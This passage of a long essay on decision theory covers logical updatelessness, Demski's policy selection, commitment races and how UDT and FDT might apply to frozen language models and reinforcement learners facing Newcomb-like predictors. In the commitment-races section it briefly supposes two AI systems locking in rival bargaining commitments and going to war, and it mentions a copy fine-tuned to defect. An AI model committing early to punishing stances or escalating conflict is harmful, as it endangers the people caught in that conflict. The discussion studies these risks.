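2. If the box is full, the agent can prove that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. It looks for this payoff first, so it takes both.
3. If the box is empty, the agent can prove that taking both boxes yields $1,000, and it finds no proof of anything higher. It takes both again.
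4. The agent therefore takes both boxes whatever the prediction is. This argument is short enough for the predictor to find, so she leaves box B empty.

A version of the agent with less computing power does better. In the same post's other case, the predictor searches through Peano arithmetic and the agent searches only ZFC proofs up to length *N*. The agent can't reproduce the predictor's search, but ZFC proves that Peano arithmetic is sound. This gives the agent a short proof that the predictor will predict one-boxing exactly when the agent one-boxes. The agent can then prove that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, so it takes one box and gets the money.

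A commenter suggests that the losing agent may be right to take both boxes, since it can't prove from its own axioms that the predictor's axioms are consistent. But trusting the predictor might not help. If the agent knew that the box was empty and that the predictor never errs, it could deduce that it will take both boxes. It would then have to evaluate one-boxing while knowing that it won't one-box, which is how spurious proofs arise.

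Dai's formula gives the same result if the agent's "mathematical intuition" runs for long enough. Once the agent has worked out the prediction, it assigns the same probability to box B being full whether it supposes that it returns "one box" or "two boxes". Taking both is then $1,000 better, as in CDT. UDT1.1 doesn't help, because with only one input a policy is just a single output. Ignoring observations doesn't help either, because the agent lost its reason to take one box by computing the prediction, not by observing anything.

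### Logical updatelessness

A *logically updateless* agent judges its options by the beliefs it had before it made any observations or worked out certain logical facts. It can still do the calculations and use the results, but it doesn't treat those results as fixed when it evaluates a policy.

*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Martín Soto, 2024) describes a counterfactual mugging decided by the parity of the trillionth digit of pi, with a payment of $100 and a prize of $1,000. An agent that gives each parity a probability of one half expects to gain $450 by being disposed to pay. If it then calculates the digit and finds that it has lost, it learns that winning was logically impossible, but a logically updateless agent still pays.

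Garrabrant (2017), in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem*, explains why it is harder to be updateless about logic than about observations. The usual models of UDT assume that the agent knows all of logic from the start, so its earliest version is as capable as any later one and can choose a policy for the later versions to follow without further thought. A real agent's later versions know more mathematics than the version that chose the policy. That early version can't list a response to every theorem it might one day prove, so it has to hand control to a complicated program that it doesn't fully understand. Garrabrant compares its position to that of a person trying to direct a more powerful AI.

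### Choosing a policy early

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) proposes a way to get much of the benefit of logical updatelessness. The agent thinks for a short time, chooses a policy for using the results of further thought, and only then thinks for longer.

The proposal uses a *logical inductor*, as does Diffractor's method. A logical inductor works like a market in mathematical statements, where the traders are programs with limited computing time. A share in a statement pays out if the statement turns out to be true, and its price serves as the statement's probability. The inductor sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. Prices therefore come to reflect patterns that the traders can detect, often before anyone has a proof.

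Let *P*ₙ be the market's prices at stage *n*. Demski's agent first runs the market to a much earlier stage, *m* = *f*(*n*), where *f* might be the logarithm. It uses the early prices to compare policies, each of which is a program that takes the later prices *P*ₙ and returns an act. It then runs the market on to stage *n* and does what the best policy returns:

$$\text{best}_n = \underset{p\in\mathcal{P}_n}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \mathbb{E}_m\big(U(x)\mid f(x)=m,\ \text{policy}(x)=p\big), \qquad A(n)=\text{best}_n(P_n)$$

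Here 𝒫ₙ is the set of available policies, 𝔼ₘ is the expected value according to the early prices, *U*(*x*) is the payoff in decision problem number *x*, and *A*(*n*) is the agent's act in problem *n*. The formula uses *x* instead of *n* because *n* may be too large for the early market to trade statements about it yet. The agent therefore evaluates policies for an unspecified problem whose policy it would choose at stage *m*. The policy can use the details of the actual problem later.

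The agent occasionally picks a policy at random, on steps that the early market can't predict. This gives it feedback about policies it would otherwise never try, so it eventually learns to take the $10 in the five-and-ten problem. The set of policies also has to grow slowly. If too many new ones arrived at once, the policy with the highest estimate would usually be one that the market had overrated. Slow growth gives traders time to find the top-rated policies and bet against them, which corrects the prices.

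In ASP, suppose that *f*(*n*) is the base-2 logarithm of *n* and that the agent can run its market to stage 1,048,576, so it chooses its policy at stage 20. The predictor can run hers to stage 1,000. At stage 20, the agent doesn't yet know the prediction, so the prices can still link a policy of one-boxing to a full box. The predictor has time to reproduce the agent's choice of policy and responds to it. The agent therefore chooses to take one box regardless of later prices, even though it will eventually be able to work out the prediction. If the predictor had stopped at stage 10, the agent could have known her prediction when it chose its policy, and the method would have failed.

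The agent can also adjust its policy to the predictor's rule. If the predictor fills the box whenever she thinks one-boxing is at least 95% likely, the best policy is to one-box slightly more than 95% of the time, which earns almost $50 more on average than always one-boxing. If she instead puts in $1,000,000 multiplied by the agent's probability *q* of one-boxing, the expected total is about $1,000,000*q* + $1,000(1 − *q*), and the agent should always take one box.

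The method also handles several other problems. In counterfactual mugging, the agent pays if the mathematical coin is too hard to calculate by stage *f*(*n*). In another problem, a designer runs an agent only after checking that it will plant flowers. Planting them is worse for the agent than not planting them, but better than not existing. The agent plants them if it chooses its policy before it can infer that it exists.

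XOR blackmail tests whether the agent can resist a misleading correlation. A predictor sends a letter demanding money if either a rare disaster has struck or the agent will pay, but not both. An agent that pays therefore gets the letter only when there has been no disaster, so paying looks like good news. But when the agent is choosing a policy, the probability of disaster is the same whether it would pay or refuse, and paying only loses money, so it refuses.

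### Why this is only a partial solution

Demski calls the method "a dirty trick", mainly because it depends on a careful choice of *f*. The policy stage must come late enough for the agent to have sensible beliefs, but early enough that it hasn't learned what it should ignore. To pay in muggings whose mathematical coins are easier to compute, the agent must choose its policy earlier, when its beliefs are worse. Demski has no general rule for choosing *f*.

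Nothing guarantees that prices at stage 20 are good enough to choose a policy for ASP, because Demski's results describe what happens as *n* grows without limit. His follow-up, *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), notes that logical induction offers essentially no guarantees about early beliefs. The agent could adopt a policy of waiting and choosing later, but to do so it needs early beliefs good enough to recognise that they are poor.

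The method fails on Troll Bridge for every *f* that keeps growing. In the version Demski considers, the troll blows up the bridge only when the agent crosses on one of its random steps. However slowly *f* grows, the policy stage eventually comes late enough for the agent to find a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, and from then on the agent crosses only on random steps.

The agent also commits to a policy at stage *f*(*n*), although it may later think of a better one. According to *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, a more satisfying agent would keep thinking about which policy to use without conflicting with its earlier self. Richard Ngo suggested in the comments that the agent could use a still earlier stage, *f*(*f*(*n*)), to decide how to use stage *f*(*n*). Soto replied that extra layers protect better against harmful knowledge but give more influence to very early beliefs,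 which may be silly.

Demski suggests that an agent may not need a special theory of counterfactuals if it can return to a state in which it doesn't yet know the answer and condition from there. Conditioning on one-boxing makes sense at stage 20 even if it no longer does at stage 1,048,576. But each stage gives a different account of what depends on the agent, and there is no criterion for which account is correct. *Doubts about Updatelessness* reports growing doubt that an agent can be updateless in full generality, rather than only in the partial way that policy selection provides.

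### Information against strategic advantage

Soto argues that *f* is hard to choose because of a basic trade-off. Knowing the trillionth digit of pi helps with decisions that depend on it, and standard theorems about the value of information support learning it. But if the agent lets all its acts depend on the digit, it will refuse to pay on the losing side of the mugging and so give up the expected $450.

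An agent that could foresee every situation would not have to choose between these benefits. It could plan to use the digit if a quiz host asks for it and to ignore it if Omega asks for money. A real agent faces a trade-off because it can't foresee most of the situations it will encounter, or which knowledge will matter in them. It has to decide in advance whether whole kinds of information should affect its actions.

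Soto argues that an agent can't get the benefits of both learning and not updating by learning everything first and then deciding what to use. If its rule for deciding depends on what it has learned, the agent has updated and loses the advantage it was trying to keep. Otherwise, it is still choosing from its earlier, more ignorant beliefs.

One commenter prefers an agent that updates on its calculations but not on its observations. This approach never discourages clear thinking, and the commenter expects muggings with mathematical coins to be rare. The drawback is that such an agent takes both boxes in ASP. Demski leaned toward a similar view in 2019, though he was uncomfortable treating empirical and logical uncertainty so differently. Soto doubts that there is a sharp line between the two, and warns that other agents might still try to gain by refusing to update on logic.

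### Commitment races

Soto thinks the same trade-off is common in bargaining, though few agents will meet a predictor like Omega. He uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. The following payoffs are illustrative.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0 | −1 |
| Go straight | 1 | −10 |

In the game of Chicken, a driver that waits to see what the other does and then picks its best response never crashes. But an opponent that knows this can commit to going straight and make the driver swerve. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how agents that care only about consequences can end up in a *commitment race*, each wanting to commit before the others. Being first in this race depends on what each agent has learned about the other when it commits, not on clock time.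 An agent may therefore have a reason to avoid even thinking about its opponent, because it might work out that the opponent has committed and that it should yield.

Let *h* be the probability the agent assigns to its opponent committing to go straight regardless. Suppose that an uncommitted opponent would swerve if the agent commits, and that two uncommitted drivers would both swerve. Committing is then worth (1 − *h*) − 10*h* = 1 − 11*h*, and waiting is worth −*h*, so committing looks better to the agent whenever *h* is below 10%. If both agents start with *h* at 5%, both commit and crash. Further thought might have shown each agent that the other had the same incentive, but only after both had committed.

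UDT makes an agent prone to this problem because it favours settling on a policy before learning how others will act. This is an advantage against agents that update, which have to respond to whatever policy the UDT agent has chosen. Demski describes the result of two UDT agents meeting as "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies but use different standards of fair bargaining. Years later they meet, each sees the other's demands as bullying, and they go to war.

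In the comments on Soto's post, Yudkowsky replies that an updateless agent doesn't have to avoid information, because its policy can use what it learns later, as Dai's agent used the draws from the urn. In Chicken, for example, the agent could plan to go straight 10% of the time if it learns that its opponent has committed to going straight. Committing would then be worth 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 to the opponent, which is less than the 0 it would get if both swerved. An opponent that knew of this policy would have no reason to commit, so the agent could safely find out what its opponent was doing.

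Soto agrees that updateless agents can use later information, but objects that they still have to decide beforehand how to use it, and that agents with different starting beliefs may choose policies that clash. The 10% policy deters only an opponent that takes it into account before committing. Against one that has already committed, it lowers the agent's expected payoff from −1 to −1.9. The opponent might also have a policy of punishing anyone who resists. So Yudkowsky's reply shows that updateless agents needn't be ignorant, but not that two of them will avoid a crash.

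Greater intelligence may not solve the problem of commitment races. Soto compares the situation to playing Go against a copy of oneself, which doesn't get easier as one improves, because the copy improves too. He doubts that most superintelligent systems would coordinate easily enough to avoid these races.

Dai is also no longer sure that UDT is on the right track. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) lists commitment races and logical updatelessness as unsolved problems. In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that an agent could resist another agent's influence by committing before simulating that agent. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and claimed only that the method could stop a small overlap between two agents' demands from escalating into disaster.

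More recent work tries to limit the damage. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) considers two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before they discover the conflict. They could promise to back down if their demands turned out to be incompatible, but each might fear that the other would exploit the promise by asking for more. The agenda treats resolving to follow UDT as a commitment too, so an agent that adopts UDT is still in the race to commit first.

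A *safe Pareto improvement* changes how agents bargain in a way that leaves all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. For instance, two agents might keep their original demands but agree that, if bargaining fails, they will fight without their most destructive weapons. Each agent has to want the change, but they don't have to agree on what is fair. The Center on Long-Term Risk is still studying when agents would want such a change. An agent that commits too early could rule out such an agreement.

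### From which state of knowledge?

A designer has to decide how much an agent should know when it selects its policy. FDT as published takes the agent's beliefs *P* and the graph *G* as given, and doesn't specify how much the agent should have worked out before they are fixed. Leaving out the condition OBS = *x* keeps observations out of the calculation, but *P* and *G* may still reflect anything the agent has learned by thinking.

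FDT's recommendation in ASP therefore depends on where the graph comes from. If the graph has an arrow from the agent's output to the prediction, the agent takes one box even after working out what the prediction is, as it does in the original Newcomb's problem. If the agent builds its own graph from what it can prove, it may already have concluded that the prediction is fixed and left out the arrow, in which case it takes both boxes. Soto similarly objects that theories like FDT need a prior over how computations affect one another, and that if this prior favours an early commitment, an FDT agent can fall into a commitment race like any other agent.

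UDT1.1 also doesn't specify how long the agent should think before it selects its policy, and a mistake in either direction can be serious. Demski warns that an AI that ignores too much may give up control to entities that we don't think exist, while one that updates too much may miss chances to cooperate. A designer who foresees a problem like ASP can write in the right policy directly. For problems that nobody has foreseen, Soto sees no rule that works for every set of starting beliefs, so the designer has to look for one that suits the agent's likely beliefs and situations.

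## A neural network whose parameters are fixed

The agents discussed so far have been programs that someone wrote to carry out a decision rule, or idealised versions of such programs. A language model is a neural network, a long calculation that depends on billions of numbers called parameters. A training process, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers by adjusting them in small steps until the network's outputs score well. The developer then usually keeps the parameters fixed while running the network for users.

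A frozen model handles text in short pieces called tokens. Given a prompt, it calculates a probability for every possible next token. A sampling program draws one of them, adds it to the text, and the calculation repeats. The draws use pseudorandom numbers that all follow from one starting number, the seed. If the software and hardware behave identically on every run, the output is

$$y = F(\theta, x, s)$$

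where *θ* stands for the parameters, *x* for the prompt and *s* for the seed. Once these three are fixed there is only one possible *y*, even before anyone runs the model. If the prompt describes Newcomb's problem, it may seem too late to ask what the model should choose.

### Does "should" still have a use?

The philosopher J. L. Mackie held a similar view about people. According to *When to take one box, when to take two*, he thought the question of what to do in Newcomb's problem was "idle" if someone's character already determined the answer.

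If that is right, the question is also pointless for most of the agents discussed so far. A hand-written deterministic program has one output for each input, which its author fixed by writing the code. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such a program is no worse off under FDT than under CDT, because under either theory it compares acts of which it can perform only one, and on this argument frozen parameters raise no new problem.

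The question is also still worth asking when we can predict the output. *Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi, 2026) contrasts two kinds of self-prediction. Professor Procrastinate predicts that he won't write a review he has strong reason to write. In what Hieronymi calls the happy cases, people predict that they will do what they have strong reason to do. A program that takes $100 because its code compares $100 with $1 resembles a happy case, in that we can predict its output by following its reasons.

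So it matters what fixed the output, though its being fixed is not itself the difficulty. The hand-written program compares payoffs as one step in producing its output. A network might do the same, or its output might come from the prompt's resemblance to a passage in its training text. We can evaluate the output in both cases, since "one box" earns more against a good predictor whatever produced it. But advice is useful only if something in the system can respond to it.

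*Meta-Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) proposes a test for when norms, including rational ones, apply to an AI system. The system must be able to change its strategy when its internal constraints change, so that it still performs as well as its resources allow. For example, one could give a model less space for written reasoning and see whether it finds another way to reach the act with the better outcome. The test concerns responsibility and does not favour any decision theory, but it makes whether rational norms apply to a given system partly an empirical question.

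### A bet on the parameters

Ahmed's bet on whether the past has fixed a choice has a close counterpart here. Let Q be the proposition that *F*(*θ*, *x*, *s*) is "Bet 2", where the prompt *x* describes the bet. The payoffs are the same as Ahmed's, so a model wins $1 if it outputs "Bet 2" and loses $1 if it outputs "Bet 1".

As before, only CDT recommends Bet 1, but the case for FDT's arrow is stronger than in Ahmed's version because Q is about the output of the function the agent is evaluating. We don't have to decide whether an ancient arrangement of particles depends on that output.

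Q is also a statement of arithmetic. Anyone with the parameters, the prompt and the seed can check whether it is true by running a copy of the model. Suppose the bookmaker does this and adds the result to the prompt. The model now receives a different prompt, *x*′, but her result was about *x*. To predict correctly for *x*′, she needs a prediction that comes true when the model reads it. If the model always does the opposite of the prediction it reads, no such prediction exists.

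To compare the two bets, we still have to suppose that the model gives an output it does not give. With *θ* fixed, this is impossible, so the supposition is a counterpossible. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks why FDT doesn't instead have the agent suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses the other act, which is at least possible. This is easy to picture for a network, because training could have ended with different parameters.

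But many different sets of parameters would change the output for *x*, and they would have different effects on other prompts. Schwarz raises the same difficulty for FDT, asking whether we can suppose that it gives a different output in one problem while holding its outputs in other problems fixed. If we can't, FDT may recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act elsewhere. The entries in a lookup table can change one at a time, but a network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a change that made it refuse one blackmailer would probably make it refuse others.

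### What the formulas assume

The formulas for FDT and UDT contain an argmax, an explicit search for the best option. A language model has no such step in its code. Training might produce something that works like such a search, but this isn't guaranteed.

A developer can add the search outside the network. *Language Models can be Utility-Maximising Agents* describes a network trained on records of actions, states and rewards. An outer program has the network predict the total future reward after each available action, then takes the action with the highest prediction. The post classifies the combined system as an EDT agent because it picks the action that is the best evidence of high reward. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for a similar arrangement when they mention that a neural network could represent an FDT agent's beliefs.

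In a comment on the post, the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld doubts that this settles which theory the system follows, since much depends on where the predictions come from. A network trained on people who go to the doctor only when they are ill will predict good health for anyone who stays at home. An agent that doesn't check its own symptoms might then stay at home because doing so predicts good health.

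The comment shows how to correct the predictions if the agent's action *A* is independent of its state of health *X*. With *U* for the utility, the corrected distribution is

$$P'(X,U\mid A)=P(X)\,P(U\mid A,X)$$

The original distribution has *P*(*X* | *A*) where the corrected one has *P*(*X*). Pearl's intervention on *A* gives the same result as the correction, but so does careful conditioning by an agent that knows how its situation differs from the training data. The example therefore doesn't show whether the agent follows CDT or EDT.

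FDT also requires a variable that represents the agent's own decision function. Developers don't build one into language models, and ordinary training doesn't require one. The closest equivalent may be a phrase such as "models like me", which the network has learned to use in text.

Dai's agent in *Towards a New Decision Theory* can read its source code, but a language model normally receives only text, which doesn't include its parameters. This can be an advantage, because a model that can't work out its own output can't prove that it will avoid an act. The spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem therefore don't arise in their original form. However, the model may have read that models like it always take one box, and a confident belief like that can distort its conditional reasoning in much the same way.

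One set of parameters also serves many instances at once, each with its own prompt. This is Dai's game with numbered copies on a much larger scale. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of just ten tokens. UDT1.1 requires listing a response to each, which no program could do. The network represents a whole policy without a list, but it links responses that a designer might have wanted to set separately.

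### Sampling and seeds

A frozen model's predictability depends on how its tokens are sampled. The temperature setting controls how strongly the sampling program favours likely tokens, and at zero the program always picks the most likely one. A commenter on *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* argues that with zero temperature or a known seed, the same input always gives the same output, so Newcomb's problem for a language model is only a question of whether the model can be predicted. The poster replies that nearly all modern models run at a temperature above zero.

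A predictor who has the parameters, the prompt and the seed can run the model in advance and never be wrong. Without the seed, she can at best know the probability of each answer.

Suppose a model takes one box with probability 0.9, and the predictor runs it once with an independent seed. She fills box B if the model takes one box in her run. Her prediction matches the model's act 82% of the time, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. But the two draws are independent, so box B is full with probability 0.9 whichever act the sampling program draws.

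FDT's recommendation therefore depends on which output it varies. If it varies the drawn answer, box B has the same chance of being full either way, and taking both boxes is $1,000 better. If it varies the probability *q* that the network assigns to one-boxing, the prediction changes too. The expected payoff is 1,000,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*) dollars, which is highest when *q* is 1. Varying *q* seems right, because the seed comes in after the network has calculated *q*, much as the cosmic ray came between the agent's decision and its act. If the predictor uses the same seed as the model, FDT recommends one-boxing whichever output it varies.

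The best policy can include a little randomness. Suppose the predictor runs the model three times with fresh seeds and fills the box if at least two runs take one box. If the model takes one box with probability *q*, the box is full with probability 3*q*² − 2*q*³. The best policy is to take both boxes about once in 6,000 times, which earns roughly eight cents more on average than always taking one. *When to take one box, when to take two* similarly finds that a participant may do best by randomising if the predictor combines several unreliable simulations.

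Seeds also affect how copies coordinate. Dai's game pays two copies $10 each if they choose different letters. If both receive the same prompt and seed, they always choose the same letter and get nothing. With independent seeds and an even chance of each letter, they choose differently half the time and average $5 each. A developer who puts a different number in each prompt can train the model to get the full $10.

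### Four places for a decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares note that one can read a formula for expected utility as a constraint on an agent's judgements, as advice on how to form them, or as an algorithm to run. Only the last requires a search inside the agent. So a decision theory could apply to a language model at several points, including some outside the network.

#### The developer

A developer chooses a training method before the model exists, so the choice causally affects the parameters, every copy's behaviour, and any later prediction based on studying the parameters. If the model will face that kind of predictor, CDT already advises the developer to build a one-boxer. A commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* uses this idea to define FDT, saying that the right act is the one that would be performed by the agent CDT recommends building.

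Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, makes a similar comparison precise. His causal models include a variable for the theory an agent follows and another for the agent's model of the world. He judges a theory by how well a population would do if an intervention made everyone follow it. Sjölander is thinking of measures such as education or policy, but a developer who trains a model and then copies it comes close to performing this intervention.

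UDT1.1 fits the developer's position better than the printed FDT formula does, because the developer settles the responses to all prompts together, before any prompt arrives. But the developer can do this without adopting an updateless theory. Adopting one would matter only if the relevant prediction came before the training, as with a forecast based on how this developer makes decisions. CDT would treat that forecast as fixed.

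A training method can also favour a decision theory by accident. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) tests whether small models can learn to combine beliefs and utilities consistently, using 20 kinds of tabular data rewritten as prose. The researchers first obtain each model's belief from the evidence alone, then vary the utilities and the wording while keeping the evidence fixed. This procedure is sensible when the act has no bearing on what the belief is about. But a model that applied it to Newcomb's problem would use the same probability that box B is full for both acts, and would therefore take both boxes, as CDT recommends.

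MacAskill expects the best decision procedure for an AI to be messier than CDT, EDT or FDT, and to depend on the AI's environment and computing power. He compares this to chess, where checkmate defines winning but good players rely on rules about openings and the value of pieces. A trained network could easily contain rules like these without any general theory.

#### The training process

UDT1.1, as McAllister describes it, can find its best policy once and then simply remember it. This is a tempting description of a frozen network, with training as the calculation and the parameters as the memory. In simplified form, training looks for

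$$\theta^{*} \approx \underset{\theta}{\operatorname{argmax}} \sum_x D(x)\, R\big(x, f_\theta(x)\big)$$

where *f*_θ is the policy that the parameters produce, *D*(*x*) is how often the prompt *x* appears in training, and *R* is the score for a response. *D* takes the place of UDT's prior, and *R* takes the place of its utility function.

The likeness has two advantages. Training can compare policies without counterpossibles, because a network with slightly different parameters is a possible object that a computer can run. Training also fits Demski's reply to MacAskill that a decision problem should come with a procedure for putting agents into it, since a training environment is such a procedure.

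But *D* is a poor substitute for a prior. Its proportions reflect which examples the developer collected or generated, and they need not match anyone's beliefs about the world. It also gives no weight to situations that never appear in it. In MacAskill's Bomb case, the predictor errs once in a trillion trillion times, and UDT weights the resulting disaster by that probability. If a developer sampled a trillion plays by agents that always take Left, the chance of including even one explosion would be about one in a trillion. If the sample included none, a network's response to the bomb would depend on how it generalises from other prompts.

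A more basic difference is that the score for *x* in the formula above depends only on the response to *x*, whereas in McAllister's formula what happens can depend on the whole policy. Each response can therefore be judged separately, and under that condition an agent that updates does just as well as an updateless one. Training on such scores does not encourage the network to pay in counterfactual mugging. It could do so only if the training environment contained something that predicts the network's other responses and the learning rule credited the prize to the payment.

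Training also changes the policy in small steps, so it can settle on a policy that no small step improves, as Diffractor's local method can. Much of a language model's training rewards it for predicting text that people wrote, which has little to do with the consequences of acting. UDT1.1 still matches training better than FDT does, since training changes a whole policy and uses no graph of logical dependence. But UDT1.1 describes an ideal that training might approach if the scores were right, not how training works.

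#### The written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can state a decision theory explicitly, as in "if my decision procedure returns 'one box', the predictor will have filled the box". The text can refer to the model's decision function, even though the network's code has no variable for it. FDT's formula fits this written reasoning better than UDT1.1's, because the reasoning starts from a prompt the model has already read and usually compares a few acts. A model could describe a policy for a handful of cases, but it could not compare all its possible policies, as UDT1.1 requires.

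A model's written argument may not be what produces its answer. In *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, two models wrote the same expected-value calculation for a variant of Newcomb's problem and drew opposite conclusions from it. A model can also write different arguments for the same prompt under different random seeds, so a predictor who has read one argument may learn little about the next.

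A network's written reasoning also becomes part of its input. If a model learned from human text that confident wording usually comes from experts, it may take its own confident wording as evidence that a claim is true. Oesterheld's comment discusses this as a possible explanation for why models make up facts, though he isn't convinced by it. The effect also suggests a risk for decisions, because an early sentence that favours one act could become evidence about which act the model will take.

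#### The outside description

An observer can ask which theory best fits a model's recorded choices without assuming that the model calculates anything. That theory may not be any of the ones in this debate. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) concludes that language models' choices support prospect theory, which describes people as judging outcomes as gains or losses and responding to how the outcomes are worded. The paper suggests that the models acquired these habits along with human language, and it finds that the effect of wording varies across scenarios.

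UDT1.1 is in one respect better suited than FDT to describing a network from its behaviour, because a record of prompts and responses is already part of a policy. FDT would also need a graph, which the record doesn't supply. But UDT's utility function can range over whole histories, so any fixed network maximises some utility function, such as one that gives 1 to histories in which the network responds exactly as it does and 0 to all others. That description doesn't predict anything. A useful description must use simple preferences and correctly predict responses to new prompts. Sensitivity to wording is evidence against any simple description of this kind, because rewording a problem changes the network's choices even when the payoffs stay the same.

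### Which function does the network compute?

FDT tells an agent to consider everything that depends on the output of its decision function, which assumes that there is a fact about which function it computes. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill denies this. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign means "negative" in both countries, the calculators compute different functions. If it means "positive" abroad, they compute the same function in different notation, even though both devices are physically unchanged.

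MacAskill thinks that whether a predictor who simulates the agent is running the agent's algorithm also depends on how her simulation is interpreted, so FDT recommends one box or two depending on an arbitrary choice. Most accounts of computation also allow one process to count as many computations. Part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm, and the agent would then have to imagine the economy changing with its decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* confirms that the general problem is hard, since even the difference between a calculator and a rock is difficult to state.

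A commenter on the critique replies that the calculators are plainly isomorphic, meaning that a simple translation turns one's answers into the other's. If an agent returns "two-box" and its simulation returns "deux boîtes", the predictor leaves the box empty in response to either. The problem determines which translation matters, because the payoffs depend on which boxes the agent takes, not on the language or electricity used. This is a good reply when the predictor acts on the simulation's output, but it helps less with the economy, where someone could devise a complicated translation after the fact. Demski accepts that a satisfactory account of computation must rule out such matches. He adds that he needs such an account anyway, because he thinks whether an organism suffers depends on which computations it performs.

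The simplest form of the objection fails when two networks have identical parameters. If two computers load the same parameter file, run the same software, and receive the same prompt and seed, they go through the same steps, so any interpretation of one computer's output works equally well for the other. MacAskill's puzzle about the calculators arises only if we use a different convention to interpret each machine's output, and here we have no reason to.

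The parameters alone do not determine the function. *FunDM* (2026) attaches a small trained component, with 1.05 million or 5.38 million parameters, to a frozen model with about eight billion. The component scores the options in a list instead of writing text. The original model and the new system share almost all their parameters but compute different functions. Two networks can also compute the same function with different parameters. For example, swapping two units within a layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of parameters but leaves every output the same.

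Fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, makes the question harder. The new parameters may differ only slightly from the old ones, and the two models may still give the same answer to most prompts. If FDT treats them as different functions, as it may treat two approximations of one theory, that seems too strict when fine-tuning changed only the model's tone. But treating all models from one base as the same function would be too loose, because a developer could fine-tune a copy to defect.

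The measure of functional similarity in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* does not require this choice. In its most general form, the measure depends on how much shorter a joint description of two programs is than two separate descriptions. The paper gives AIs built from one base model as an example of similar agents. A base model and its fine-tuned copy should score highly, because once the base model is described, describing the copy takes little more than a list of changes.

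The exact score depends on the computer language used for the descriptions and how the programs are encoded, so some of the arbitrariness MacAskill identified returns. The researchers reduce its importance by proving that, for any such choice, their prior links agents to the rest of the world and includes universes with arbitrarily high degrees of similarity. But the score compares whole programs, and a short list of changes can reverse the one response that matters, so a copy trained to defect may still score as very similar.

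A more direct method is to run both models on the relevant prompts and count how often they agree. On the Newcomb-like questions in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, two random policies agree about 34% of the time, so a match rate of 60% is about two-fifths of the way from chance to complete agreement. Some of those questions test whether a model understands decision theory rather than what it would choose.

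A version of UDT that uses conditionals can work with the rate at which the models' choices match, provided that rate applies to the game at hand. Applying FDT also requires knowing why the choices match. The models' common base is a shared cause, like the lesion in the smoking problem, and FDT ignores correlations that come only from such a cause. But the base is also part of the calculation each model performs when it decides, which makes it more like a shared decision function. The FDT paper's contrast between predictors and lesions does not settle which comparison is better.

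In a related objection, MacAskill imagines gradually making a lesion-like process more like a predictor, and argues that at some point a tiny physical change would reverse FDT's advice. Demski replies that any theory that picks the best option has such points, because a small change in value can change which option is best.

Fine-tuning illustrates when this reply works. Suppose a model plays a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 against a copy of itself that fine-tuning gradually changes. If the two models' choices match with probability *q*, the advantage of cooperating is 4*q* − 3. It falls smoothly from 1 when they always match to 0.6 at 90% and zero at 75%, so the advice switches from cooperating to defecting at the point where the two are equally good. But if FDT requires identical functions, the advantage drops from 1 to −1 as soon as fine-tuning changes a single response,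 even to an unrelated prompt.

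## Reinforcement learners whose policy is predicted

A predictor may also study a model while training is still changing its parameters. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. If such a learner repeatedly plays Newcomb's problem against a predictor who reads its current parameters, it can end up taking one box or two, depending on how it adjusts its behaviour and what the predictor knows.

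### A predictor who knows the odds

The learner takes one box with probability *p*. The predictor knows *p* but lacks the seed, so she fills box B with probability *p*, independently of the act. On average,

- one-boxing returns 1,000,000*p* dollars;
- two-boxing returns 1,000,000*p* + 1,000 dollars.

A learner might estimate the return of each act and shift probability towards the better one, slowly enough for its estimates to keep up. When *p* is 90%, it estimates $900,000 for one-boxing and $901,000 for two-boxing, so it lowers *p*. When *p* is 50%, the estimates are $500,000 and $501,000, so it lowers *p* again. Two-boxing always looks better, but each reduction in *p* lowers the return of both acts. The learner ends up taking two boxes almost always and earning about $1,000 a round.

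This can take a long time. When *p* is 50%, the payoffs vary so much that the learner needs about a million rounds before the $1,000 difference is as large as the typical sampling error.

A learner could instead compare whole policies, which here means comparing values of *p*. As for the sampled language model, the average return of a policy is

$$J(p) = 1{,}000{,}000p + 1{,}000(1-p)$$

If this learner plays many rounds with *p* at 40% and then many with *p* at 60%, it averages $400,600 and then $600,400. It therefore raises *p* until it always takes one box.

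### What the policy gradient leaves out

Policy-gradient methods change a policy's parameters in the direction that should raise its average return, so one might expect them to find one-boxing too. But the standard estimator assumes that the environment stays the same when the policy changes. It weights each reward by how much a small increase in *p* would change the probability of the act taken, relative to that probability. The weight is 1/*p* after one-boxing and −1/(1 − *p*) after two-boxing. The average of the weighted rewards is

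$$p\cdot\frac{1}{p}\cdot 1{,}000{,}000p \;-\; (1-p)\cdot\frac{1}{1-p}\cdot(1{,}000{,}000p+1{,}000) = -1{,}000$$

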